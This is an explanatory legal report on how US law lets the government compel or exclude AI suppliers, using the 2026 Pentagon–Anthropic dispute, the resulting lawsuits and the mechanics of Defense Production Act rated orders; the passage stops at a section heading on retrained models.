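# Government Compulsion and Exclusion of AI Providers under US National Security Law

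## The two kinds of power and the dispute that tested them

United States law gives the federal government two opposite powers over companies that supply technology for national defense. The government can compel a company to provide its products, on the ground that the country's defense depends on them. It can also exclude a company, on the ground that its products would endanger government systems. In February 2026 the Department of War (the name the Department of Defense, also called the Pentagon, has used since September 2025) threatened to use both powers against the AI developer Anthropic, and then excluded it. Anthropic sued in two courts, and by late September they had issued opposite rulings.

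Compulsion rests mainly on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put defense orders first, allocate supplies and fund production. Its central tool is the rated order, which a supplier must generally accept and fill before its other orders. Exclusion rests on newer procurement statutes. One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 ("Section 3252"), lets the Pentagon exclude a source from procurements for national security systems, which are government information systems used for intelligence, military command, weapons or similar purposes. Another, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 ("Section 4713"), is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and lets agency heads exclude risky sources and products. Both require a designation, a formal finding that a supplier or its products present a supply chain risk.

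An agency uses neither power when it simply decides not to buy. If it prefers another vendor or dislikes a vendor's terms, it can let a contract run out and award the next one elsewhere. It does not have to find that the vendor is dangerous, and the vendor stays free to sell to everyone else, including other companies that work for the same agency. Both sides in the Anthropic litigation accept that the Pentagon has this freedom. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer argued at oral argument in May that if the model does not meet the government's needs, the government can decline to buy it without a declaration that damages the company's reputation. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, likewise wrote that the Pentagon chose a rarely used statute when it could have wound down the relationship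 through ordinary procurement channels.

The difference is financial as well as legal, because the government's measures threatened more of Anthropic's business than the loss of one customer, even a very large one, would have. Anthropic's main agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company expected that if all the measures took effect, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its 2026 revenue overall. More than a hundred business customers wrote to ask what the measures meant for them. One partner replaced Claude, Anthropic's AI model, with a competitor's model on a contract for the Food and Drug Administration, which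 is not a defense agency.

It can be hard to tell whether an agency has excluded a provider or simply chosen not to buy from it. When civilian agencies dropped Claude in early 2026, the government's lawyers described this as "internal IT housekeeping", a choice among optional AI models. The California court rejected that description for eight civilian agencies because they had issued final orders to stop using Anthropic's products, and had done so to carry out a presidential instruction. For five others, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, it found no final decision in the record and ruled for the government on that claim. Why an agency stopped using a product, and whether its decision was final, can therefore matter as much as whether it stopped.

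### What AI companies sell to the government

The government can apply these powers to model providers and compute providers. A model provider develops an AI model and supplies it directly or through others. A compute provider supplies the chips, data centers or cloud capacity used to train and run models. The roles overlap. For example, a large cloud company may rent machines to a model provider for training, and then to the government for running the finished model.

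A military user therefore rarely deals with the model provider alone. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used "Claude Gov", a set of models that Anthropic built for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic supplies the model to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor, the company that holds the main government contract. Cloud companies and the Pentagon then run their own security tests and evaluations before the model is approved for operational use. Other contractors build Claude into their own products or use it to make what they sell to the government. As a result, banning one model provider can disrupt contracts it is not a party to.

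According to undisputed evidence before the California court, once a model is running on a Pentagon system, Anthropic cannot view the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. It also cannot patch the model like ordinary software. To change the model's behavior, Anthropic has to train a new one, which goes through testing again before it replaces the old one.

The provider's influence lies mostly in what it does beforehand. It can train a model to refuse certain requests, attach monitoring software, and write usage restrictions into the contract. The monitoring software on Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see, and it cannot intervene. The usage policy for Pentagon platforms was looser than the commercial one and permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.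 Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those two prohibitions. The dispute began over the contract terms, and the Pentagon later defended the exclusion partly by citing what Anthropic might train into the model.

### From contract to blacklist

Until late 2025 the government showed no sign of regarding Anthropic as a risk. Intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. The usage restrictions were already in place when the Pentagon's security agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic the $200 million agreement, and in August the company announced a deal with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, to offer Claude Gov to all three branches.

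The dispute began that fall, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause that allowed the department and its contractors "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. From December 4, 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet be trusted to run lethal weapons on its own, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another vendor, so it could have simply decided not to buy from Anthropic at any point.

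On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made the Pentagon's negotiating position general policy, issuing a memorandum that required an "any lawful use" provision in every contract under which the department buys AI services. Amodei publicly argued for limits in a long essay in January and an interview with the *New York Times* on February 12.

Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. The government did not dispute the account of the meeting given by Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but added that the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He set a deadline of 5:00 p.m. on February 27. If Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by then, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every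 other agency. He warned that the Pentagon might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies that already relied on it, such as the Pentagon. He also threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help during the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company, and that Anthropic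 would continue to serve the Pentagon for up to six months. The government thus carried out its threat to exclude Anthropic but not its threat to use the Defense Production Act, though it still expected the company to keep supplying it during the phase-out.

After the announcement, Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum dated March 2. The Pentagon then formally notified Anthropic of the designations in two letters dated March 3, one under each exclusion statute. The Section 3252 letter was much narrower than Hegseth's post. Legally, it excluded Anthropic, as contractor or subcontractor, from procurements for national security systems. The Section 4713 designation covered more of the Pentagon's information technology. Both statutes required the Pentagon to find that measures less intrusive than exclusion were not reasonably available. Negotiations continued, though. On the morning of March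 4, the day Anthropic received the letters, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks.

### Two lawsuits and where they stand

Anthropic sued on March 9 and had to file in two courts. Challenges to an exclusion under Section 4713 go only to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, and the company had 60 days to file there (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). No such rule covers Section 3252, so Anthropic challenged that designation, along with the two social media posts and the civilian agencies' actions, in the federal trial court in San Francisco (the California court).

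On March 26 the California court issued a preliminary injunction that stopped the government from enforcing the posts and the Section 3252 designation while the case went on. On August 27 the court entered final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims, holding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it due process and misused Section 3252.

The government won in Washington. On April 8, a three-judge panel refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation during the case (order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on June 3 after Anthropic asked it to reconsider. Anthropic then challenged that decision in a second petition, which Foretek (2026) described as protective in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of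 Pentagon Designation*. On September 25, the same panel rejected both petitions by two votes to one. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority concluded that the Pentagon had ample support for finding a risk and had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials backed the request, warning that the panel's ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse points to three major cases since 2018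 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings for the executive, but three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

The California case may also continue on appeal. The government had appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from the California court, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The day after the August judgment, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal again. By then, the California court had refused to delay its permanent injunction by even seven days and had left the exact terms of relief to a separate order. Unless a higher court suspends that judgment, the measures stand as follows.

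| Measure | Whom or what it reaches | Position after the rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's instruction of February 27 | All federal agencies | The California court held that agencies acted unlawfully in carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on dealings with Anthropic | Any company that does business with the military, even on unrelated work | The California court held that he had no authority to impose it |
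| Section 3252 designation | Procurements for national security systems | The California court held it unlawful |
| Section 4713 designation | The Pentagon's information technology, including subcontracts for Pentagon work | In force; the D.C. Circuit panel upheld it |

For most practical purposes, Anthropic remains shut out of the Pentagon but not out of the rest of the government or the wider market. A defense contractor may use Claude in its commercial business but not in Pentagon work that the Section 4713 designation covers. A civilian agency may buy Claude or choose a competitor. Anthropic's victory over the Section 3252 designation does not put Claude back on military systems, because the Section 4713 designation separately bars it and the California court left the Pentagon free to pick another vendor by lawful means. If the full D.C. Circuit agreed to rehear the case, that alone would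 not lift the exclusion either. The panel declined in April to suspend the Section 4713 designation, so it stays in force until a court sets it aside or the Pentagon withdraws it.

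## How the Defense Production Act compels a supplier

The Pentagon never acted on its threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, so neither court had to decide what the Act would have allowed. Title I, on priorities and allocations, lets the government make a company deliver a product it would rather not sell, or deliver it sooner than it planned. The rest of the Act mostly lets the government offer money, gather information or help companies cooperate.

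The original Act, passed during the Korean War, had seven titles. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog group, Congress renewed only Titles I, III (funding) and VII (general provisions) in 1953. The others expired, including those that let the government requisition property and set price and wage ceilings. The government can therefore use the Act to make a company fill its orders first, but not to take over the company.

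| Tool | What the government can do | Can a company refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Rated order (50 U.S.C. § 4511) | Put a defense order ahead of a supplier's other work | Only on grounds listed in the regulation |
| Allocation (§ 4511) | Direct how materials, services or facilities are divided among users | Generally no |
| Funding (Title III) | Lend, guarantee loans, buy or subsidize in order to expand production | Yes |
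| Industry survey (§ 4555) | Demand information about a company's business | Generally no |
| Voluntary agreement (§ 4558) | Let competitors coordinate, with protection from antitrust suits | Yes |

### What the government must find

The threshold for a rated order is low. Under § 4511(a), the president may require a company to put certain orders first if he deems this "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The text reprinted by FindLaw, a legal reference site, also requires him to find the company capable of performing the order. He does not have to declare an emergency, show a shortage or try an ordinary purchase first. The Act defines "national defense" broadly, covering military and energy production, homeland security, space, stockpiling, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure.

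The Act requires stricter findings before the government can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. Under § 4511(b), as published on govinfo, the president must find that the material is "scarce and critical" and essential to the national defense. He must also find that the government cannot otherwise meet defense needs "without creating a significant dislocation" of normal civilian distribution, severe enough to cause appreciable hardship.

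If the Pentagon wants 5,000 processors from a chip foundry before the foundry serves its commercial customers, it needs to meet only the § 4511(a) threshold, even if those customers then wait months. If the government wanted to decide how many processors each civilian buyer in the country could have, it would need the § 4511(b) findings. The boundary between these cases is unclear because enough rated orders for a scarce product could in practice determine who else gets any, and the statute sets no percentage at which that becomes control of general distribution.

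The statute's wording requires the § 4511(b) findings only for control of general distribution. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service, describes them as a condition on Title I as a whole. If that broader reading were right, the government would have to show scarcity before it placed a routine rated order for aircraft parts.

The Act has no general definition of "essential". The word appears in particular findings, where it describes materials or products rather than companies. The government must find a material essential to the national defense before controlling its general distribution. Under Title III, the president must make a similar finding about an industrial resource, material or critical technology item before using certain funding powers. Ordinary rated orders require no such finding. Hegseth warned that he might declare Anthropic essential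 to national security, but § 4511(a) does not require that declaration. He could have met a lower standard, and declaring the company essential would not by itself have given him any power over its contract terms.

### Who can place a rated order

The Act gives these powers to the president, who has delegated most of them. In Executive Order 13603, signed in March 2012, President Obama divided the Title I authority among six departments by type of resource. For example, the Department of Energy handles energy, and the Department of Health and Human Services handles health resources. The Department of Defense received only water resources. The Department of Commerce covers all other materials, services and facilities, according to a summary of the division in the Code of Federal Regulations.

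The Pentagon places most rated orders because Commerce has delegated to it the authority to rate its own contracts. A contracting officer can rate an order without going to the White House, and Pentagon contracts routinely carry a rating. Many suppliers fill these orders without thinking of themselves as compelled. NDIA, a trade association for the defense industry, credits the rating system with getting body armor and mine-resistant vehicles to troops faster.

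Executive Order 13603 limits the delegated authority to programs that a cabinet secretary has determined in writing to be necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. The secretary of defense makes this determination for military programs. It usually covers a whole program, such as missiles or ships, rather than each purchase or supplier. The order is stricter about the civilian market, where the department concerned must make the § 4511(b) findings and obtain the president's approval before it controls a material's general distribution.

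### From order to delivery

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the detailed rules, the *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (15 C.F.R. Part 700). The bureau rewrote these rules in *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014) to carry out changes Congress had made in 2009, and added standards for allocations. Other departments have parallel rules for food, health, transport and the other resources they oversee.

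A rated order must contain a priority rating, a specific delivery date, the signature of an authorized person, and a statement that the order is certified for national defense use and that the recipient must follow the regulation. "As soon as possible" does not count as a specific delivery date. A letter or social media post that only announced that the government was using the Act would therefore not be a rated order.

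The rating combines a priority level, DO or DX, with a code for the program, such as A1 for aircraft. A DO order takes precedence over all unrated orders, commercial or governmental, and a DX order also takes precedence over DO orders. The Pentagon reserves DX for a short list of programs that the secretary or deputy secretary has approved as especially urgent.

Under the regulation, a supplier fills conflicting orders of equal rank in the sequence of their required delivery dates, and uses the date of receipt only to choose between orders due on the same day. The foundry SkyWater Technology applies a slightly different rule, "first in, first out", in its *Summary of DPAS Requirements* (2025).

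A supplier must accept or reject an order in writing, normally within 15 working days of receiving a DO order or 10 working days of receiving a DX order, and must give reasons for a rejection. Emergency preparedness orders can set much shorter deadlines, with a minimum of 12 hours if the government is preparing for an imminent hazard and six hours if the hazard has already occurred. The Code of Federal Regulations requires such an order to state its purpose and the time limit.

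The general duty to accept has exceptions. In some cases the regulation requires a supplier to reject the order as written:

- It cannot deliver by the requested date. It must then offer the earliest date it can meet, and a conflict with unrated or lower-rated work is not an excuse.
- Delivery on that date would interfere with rated orders of equal or higher priority that it has already accepted. Here too, it must offer the earliest possible date.
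- It receives several rated orders of equal priority on the same day and cannot fill them all. It accepts those it can fill, in order of delivery date, and rejects the others.

Other grounds for rejection are optional, and a supplier that uses them may not discriminate among customers. It may reject an order if the buyer will not meet regularly established terms of sale or payment, or if it does not supply the item or cannot perform the service. It may also decline to sell something it makes only for its own use, if it has filled no orders for that item in the past two years. If it has sold some, it must accept rated orders up to the amount it sold in that period. It may reject an order from a private company that makes the item itself. It may also refuse an order if acceptance would violate another order or regulation that Commerce has issued under the Act.

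None of these grounds covers a supplier whose only objection is to the military's purpose. A company that already sells an item on ordinary terms, and can deliver it in time, has little basis for refusing a rated order for more of it. A company that does not make the item is much better protected. But Commerce can also direct a supplier to accept an order it could otherwise reject, so these protections depend partly on the government choosing not to use that power.

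The supplier then has to schedule its work to meet the delivery date, but it must change its existing schedule only if it would otherwise miss that date. If the foundry in the earlier example can make 5,000 processors on idle equipment, its commercial customers may face no delay. If its production lines are full, it has to delay unrated orders.

The rating also applies down the supply chain. A contractor with a rated order must use the same rating when it buys the parts and services it needs to fill that order, and its suppliers must do the same with their own suppliers. A company can therefore receive a rated order from a private customer several steps removed from the Pentagon and have the same duty to accept it. A contractor may leave the rating off small purchases if it can get timely delivery without it. It may not use the rating to buy more than it needs for the government's order,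 or to get its own commercial supplies faster.

### Prices and terms of sale

Two provisions govern the prices and conditions a supplier can set. The regulation lets a supplier reject a rated order if the buyer is unwilling or unable to meet "regularly established terms of sale or ...", a phrase that does not mention prices. Under a separate ban on discrimination, which appears in both the statute (§ 4557) and the regulation, a supplier may not charge higher prices for a rated order than for comparable unrated orders, or impose different terms and conditions. The Code of Federal Regulations (2003) already contained this ban.

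A supplier's usual terms therefore determine what it can require of the Pentagon. A foundry that asks every customer for a 30 percent deposit can ask the Pentagon for one too. It cannot require a deposit only from the Pentagon, or charge extra for the disruption if it would not charge a comparable commercial customer for a rush order. A rating also does not entitle the Pentagon to a discount. Section 4514 bars the president from using the Act to impose wage or price controls without further authorization from Congress.

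The benchmark is less useful when a product has no regular market. If a company has built something for a single government customer, there may be no comparable order from which to determine its established terms, and the two sides will have to negotiate or ask Commerce for help. It is also unsettled whether a model provider's usage restrictions are "terms of sale".

### Penalties and protection

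A company that willfully refuses a valid rated order commits a crime punishable under § 4513 by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a large company, but the prison term is serious for an executive who decides to refuse. The government can also ask a court for an injunction, which would probably matter more in a real dispute, since the point of a rated order is to get the product.

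A supplier that thinks an order is unfair or mistaken can ask Commerce for an adjustment or exception. It can argue, for instance, that the order causes it exceptional hardship that others in its position do not suffer. It must normally keep complying while Commerce considers the request.

Compliance can put a company in breach of its other contracts, so § 4557 provides that nobody is liable for damages or penalties for an act or failure to act that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order under the Act. The protection applies even if a court later holds the order invalid. Without it, a supplier would have a strong reason to challenge every doubtful order before breaching a contract to comply.

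Courts have read the Act to give a supplier a defense when someone sues it, but not to oblige the government to pay the supplier's losses. Eastern Air Lines sued McDonnell Douglas for delivering jetliners late during the Vietnam War, when the government had pressed manufacturers, often informally, to put military work first. In 1976 a federal appeals court overturned a large jury verdict for the airline and held that the Act could excuse delays caused by those informal requests. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), however, the Supreme Court refused to make the government reimburse chemical companies for settling lawsuits over Agent Orange, a herbicide they had made under rated orders.

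### Allocation

When rated orders are not enough, the government can issue allocation orders. Commerce can order a company to reserve capacity for future rated orders, to take or stop taking a particular action, or to limit how much of a material goes to a given use. It has far less experience with these orders than with priority ratings, which it has used throughout the Act's history.

The regulation lets Commerce use allocation only if priority ratings would not secure enough supply for national defense, or would cause a severe and prolonged disruption to the normal economy. Commerce must also spread the burden fairly among suppliers and may not make any one company give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. Most of these limits come from the regulation, not from § 4511(a), so Commerce could loosen them by changing its own rules, but it could not remove the findings that §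 4511(b) requires.

### "Invoking" the Act without compelling anyone

In 2026 the president used the Defense Production Act more often to offer money than to give companies orders. News reports often say that a president has "invoked" the Act, which can sound as if he has ordered a company to do something. Jeyaretnam (2026) reported in *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* on a formal determination that shortfalls in energy production were a risk to national defense. Earlier that month the administration had announced up to $150 million for refineries under Title III, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026).

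Title III lets the government lend to companies, guarantee their loans, buy their products or promise future purchases, so that they expand production. Before using the purchase and subsidy powers, the president generally has to determine that the product is essential to national defense, that industry cannot reasonably be expected to provide it in time without help, and that the purchase or subsidy is the most practical and cost-effective option. These conditions, which protect public funds more than suppliers, are stricter than the threshold for a rated order, even though a company can turn the money down.

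The conditions still allow a wide range of projects. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) traced a $1 billion fund that Congress created in July 2025 with almost no written instructions. The administration put $42 million of it toward a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, citing a presidential determination that natural gas capacity was critical to defense operations. The Congressional Research Service reported that the Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion under the Act for fiscal year 2027, including $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions.

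Industry surveys compel companies only to provide information. Under § 4555 the government can require reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony, and a willful refusal is a crime. In November 2026 the Pentagon and the Commerce Department announced one such survey of about 500 manufacturers, on the obstacles to 3D printing defense parts (Newsroom America). The Biden administration relied on the same power when it moved to require reports from AI developers.

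Competitors that divide up production or share plans risk an antitrust suit. Section 4558 lets the government bring them together to do so under voluntary agreements for national defense, and gives participants a defense against antitrust and breach-of-contract claims. The attorney general must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve an agreement's purpose. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to coordinate the supply of protective equipment and other medical goods during the COVID-19 pandemic.

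The munitions memorandum of June 2026 appears to be a use of this voluntary power. The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026) reported that the war with Iran had run down American weapon stocks, including interceptor missiles. On June 11, Trump wrote to Hegseth that "conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to the national defense", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. Section 4558 requires this finding before the government consults companies about voluntary agreements, but Title I does not. The finding allows missile makers and their suppliers to meet under government supervision, but it does not oblige any of them to accept an order, change a price or join an agreement.

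An announcement like this can still pressure companies, because the same officials can place rated orders the next day. But a company that hears the government has invoked the Act should first ask which section the government used and whether an order has arrived.

### Whether the Act is in force

The Act's temporary parts include the power to place rated orders, the allocation power, Title III funding and industry surveys. As of December 5, 2026, these parts are in force, but only until December 11. They had been due to expire on September 30, but Congress extended them in a clause of a stopgap spending law (Congressional Record, 2026). GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that the bill became law on September 2.

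Four sections of the Act are permanent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). They cover the limit on wage and price controls, the protection from liability, voluntary agreements and the government's review of foreign investments. If Congress did nothing, the effort that the June memorandum began could therefore continue after December 11, but the government could not issue new rated orders under the Act.

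Congress has missed such a deadline before, and most of the Act lapsed from September 30, 2025, until November. The law firm Haynes Boone, in *Defense Production Act Lapse*, expected the loss of the rating authority to have the widest effect on government contractors. By November 30, 2026, Congress had not finished its annual spending bills or passed a new stopgap, and Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, described another short funding extension as the most likely outcome. That bill could also extend the Act, as the September one did, but a stopgap that dealt only with spending would not.

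A pending House bill, the DPA Modernization Act (H.R. 7688), would provide a longer renewal, extending the temporary parts to September 2031. It would also let the president use the priority power only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but by mid-August it had no Senate counterpart. The new condition might constrain a president less than it seems to, because presidents have kept some national emergencies in force for decades. Still, the government would have to connect its order to such an emergency or disaster, which it does not have to do now.

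### Other powers, and the need for a statute

If the Act lapsed or did not cover what the government wanted, the closest substitute would be a section of the Selective Service Act, 50 U.S.C. § 3816. It lets the president place mandatory orders for articles or materials that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear program. If a company refuses, the president can take possession of its plant, with fair compensation, and a court can impose up to three years in prison. These remedies are harsher than any in the Defense Production Act, but the section covers a narrower range of purchases and does not expressly mention services.

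President George H. W. Bush used this statute in January 1991, just before the Gulf War, when the Defense Production Act had lapsed. He also relied on a military procurement law, descended from the National Defense Act of 1916, that lets the government place compulsory orders and seize factories in wartime or when war is imminent. The government could therefore still put military orders first, but only within the limits of older, narrower statutes.

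Other emergency laws are less useful for compelling a supplier. The Communications Act lets the president control certain communications facilities during a war or threat of war. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most economic sanctions, applies after the president declares an emergency over a threat from abroad. It lets him block transactions and freeze property in which foreigners have an interest, but not order an American company to produce something for the government. Declaring a national emergency does not create that power either, because a declaration only activates powers that Congress has placed in other statutes.

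A president cannot fill gaps in the Act by appealing to military need alone. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1952. That April, with American troops fighting in Korea and the steelworkers' union about to strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Truman argued that a stoppage would endanger the soldiers, and relied on his constitutional powers as president and commander in chief.

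The companies sued and won, six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president's power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither provided it. He reasoned that the power to command armies abroad did not include a power to seize private property at home to keep labor disputes from stopping production. He also held that setting the policy under which the government takes private property was lawmaking, which is Congress's job.

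When Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, the Defense Production Act still contained a title on requisitioning property, and the Selective Service Act also allowed seizures. In the court case that followed, the government admitted that it had not met the conditions of either statute, and called the Defense Production Act's procedure too cumbersome and slow for the crisis. In 1947, Congress had also considered and rejected a general power to seize plants in labor disputes. Congress had therefore not left the matter open when Truman acted.

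Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in the steel seizure case, which later courts have often used as a guide, tied a president's power to the position Congress has taken. In his account, that power is greatest when the president acts with Congress's authorization, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and lowest when he acts against Congress's expressed or implied will. Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group.

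Congress has authorized rated orders that follow § 4511(a) and the regulation, so a supplier resisting an order has to argue that it exceeds the statute or violates some other right. If an official used a rated order to demand something Title I does not cover, *Youngstown* would prevent the president from supplying the missing authority himself. Congress let the requisition title expire the year after that decision and has not brought it back. A president could not use the Defense Production Act to take over a company's operations today. He would have to satisfy the conditions of one of the seizure statutes or ask Congress for a new law.

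## What could be demanded of model and compute providers

The Pentagon never sent Anthropic a rated order, so its exact demand remains unknown. According to AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026), the Pentagon might have required Anthropic either to remove restrictions from its contract or to adapt the model itself to work without built-in safety limits. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026) that the legal answer depends on which of these the government wanted.

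Rozenshtein divides § 4511(a) into two powers. The first lets the government put its orders ahead of a company's other orders, and agencies use it regularly, including for software and IT services. The second lets the government control how a company distributes its goods and services or force the company to accept new work, and it is largely untested. The more a demand differs from what a company already sells, the more the government has to rely on the second power.

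| Demand | Material, service or facility? | Does the company already supply it? | Can the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster delivery of an existing model | Service | Yes | Rarely, if the Pentagon accepts its usual terms |
| The same model without usage restrictions | Service | Disputed | Perhaps, if the restrictions are established terms of sale |
| A model retrained to drop refusals | Probably a service | Usually not | Probably, unless Commerce directs otherwise |
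| The model's weights | Arguably a material | Usually not | Probably, unless Commerce directs otherwise |
| Computing capacity ahead of other customers | Service | Yes | Rarely, if the Pentagon accepts its usual terms |
| A general allocation of chips or cloud time | Chips are materials; cloud time is a service | Yes | No, if the government has met the conditions for allocation |

The Act's definitions are broad enough to cover most of what AI companies sell. Under *50 U.S.C. § 4552*, as reprinted by FindLaw, "services" include any effort needed for or incidental to "other national defense programs and activities". Running a model for the Pentagon easily fits this definition. Chips are materials, and data centers are facilities. Weights, the numbers a model learns in training and uses to produce its answers, are harder to classify because they are a digital file, but the Act counts products,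 and technical information ancillary to their use, as materials.

Commerce's regulation, as published in CustomsMobile's *Title 15*, generally does not apply to energy or to certain communications services. A rated order for cloud capacity under Commerce's rules therefore does not give the provider priority for the electricity it needs.

### An existing model, sooner

Suppose the Pentagon wants its requests to a model answered before those of commercial customers at busy times. The provider already sells this service, so it would have little basis for refusing a rated order, and its other customers would have to wait. A general contract to supply the model as needed does not satisfy the regulation without delivery dates, so the Pentagon would have to put a delivery date on each order it placed under the contract. Each order would count as rated from the day the provider received it.

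There is precedent for making companies keep supplying what they already sell. According to AP, the Clinton and George W. Bush administrations used the Act to keep electricity and natural gas flowing to California utilities during an energy crisis.

The government could have used the same approach during Anthropic's six-month phase-out by placing a rated order for continued access to Claude Gov. That order would have had a much firmer legal basis than the threats in Trump's post. But an order on the existing terms would have kept the bans the Pentagon wanted removed, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

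### The same model without usage restrictions

The government's best argument is that a model without usage restrictions is the same product, because its weights and capabilities do not change. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two prohibitions, so it would only have to delete them from a contract, without building anything.

On this view, the exception for "regularly established terms of sale or payment" covers commercial matters such as deposits and payment dates, and does not let a supplier control how the military uses a product it has bought. The government could also rely on the allocation power, which lets the president allocate services "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he thinks necessary. It would argue that "conditions" can include permission for all lawful uses.

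Anthropic's best argument is that its two restrictions are part of the service it sells. No customer can buy Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, so an order for that use would request "a service not performed", which a supplier may reject. Even if that use counts as the same service, the restrictions are established terms. They were in the Pentagon's agreement, and Anthropic kept them when it relaxed other restrictions for national security customers.

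Anthropic's willingness to relax those other restrictions helps the government somewhat, because the government could argue that terms a company negotiates customer by customer are not "regularly established". That argument is weaker against the two prohibitions, which did not change.

The allocation argument has a different weakness. Commerce's own rules reserve allocation for when priority ratings do not work well enough, and the Pentagon had access to Claude but disagreed with the terms. eCFR's *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order* also forbids a supplier to impose terms that differ from those it used before it received the order. Anthropic could say that it was keeping its old terms, as the rule allows.

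Lawyers disagree about who would win. Rozenshtein quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who thought neither side had a "slam dunk". Rozenshtein himself thought the broad allocation language arguably favored the government. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told AP that nobody had used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service, and he expected the government to lose. The lack of precedent gives a court little reason to assume that Congress intended this use, though it does not settle what the statute means.

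Under the regulation as written, Anthropic has the better argument against an ordinary rated order. Its position would be weaker if Commerce used its power to override a refusal. Anthropic would then have to argue that the statute itself does not allow the demand.

A provider that has already sold its model for all lawful uses cannot easily claim that an unrestricted version is a product it does not supply. It also may not impose harsher terms on a rated order than on a comparable unrated one. Rozenshtein wrote that by late February other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work. Agreeing to those terms voluntarily may make it easier for the government to compel the same supply later.

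A company that received such an order would probably not refuse outright, since willful refusal is a crime. Rozenshtein and Bullock expected it to comply under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, which a court can sometimes grant within days. The threat of an order could also be enough, if a company gave in rather than risk losing in court.

### A retrained model

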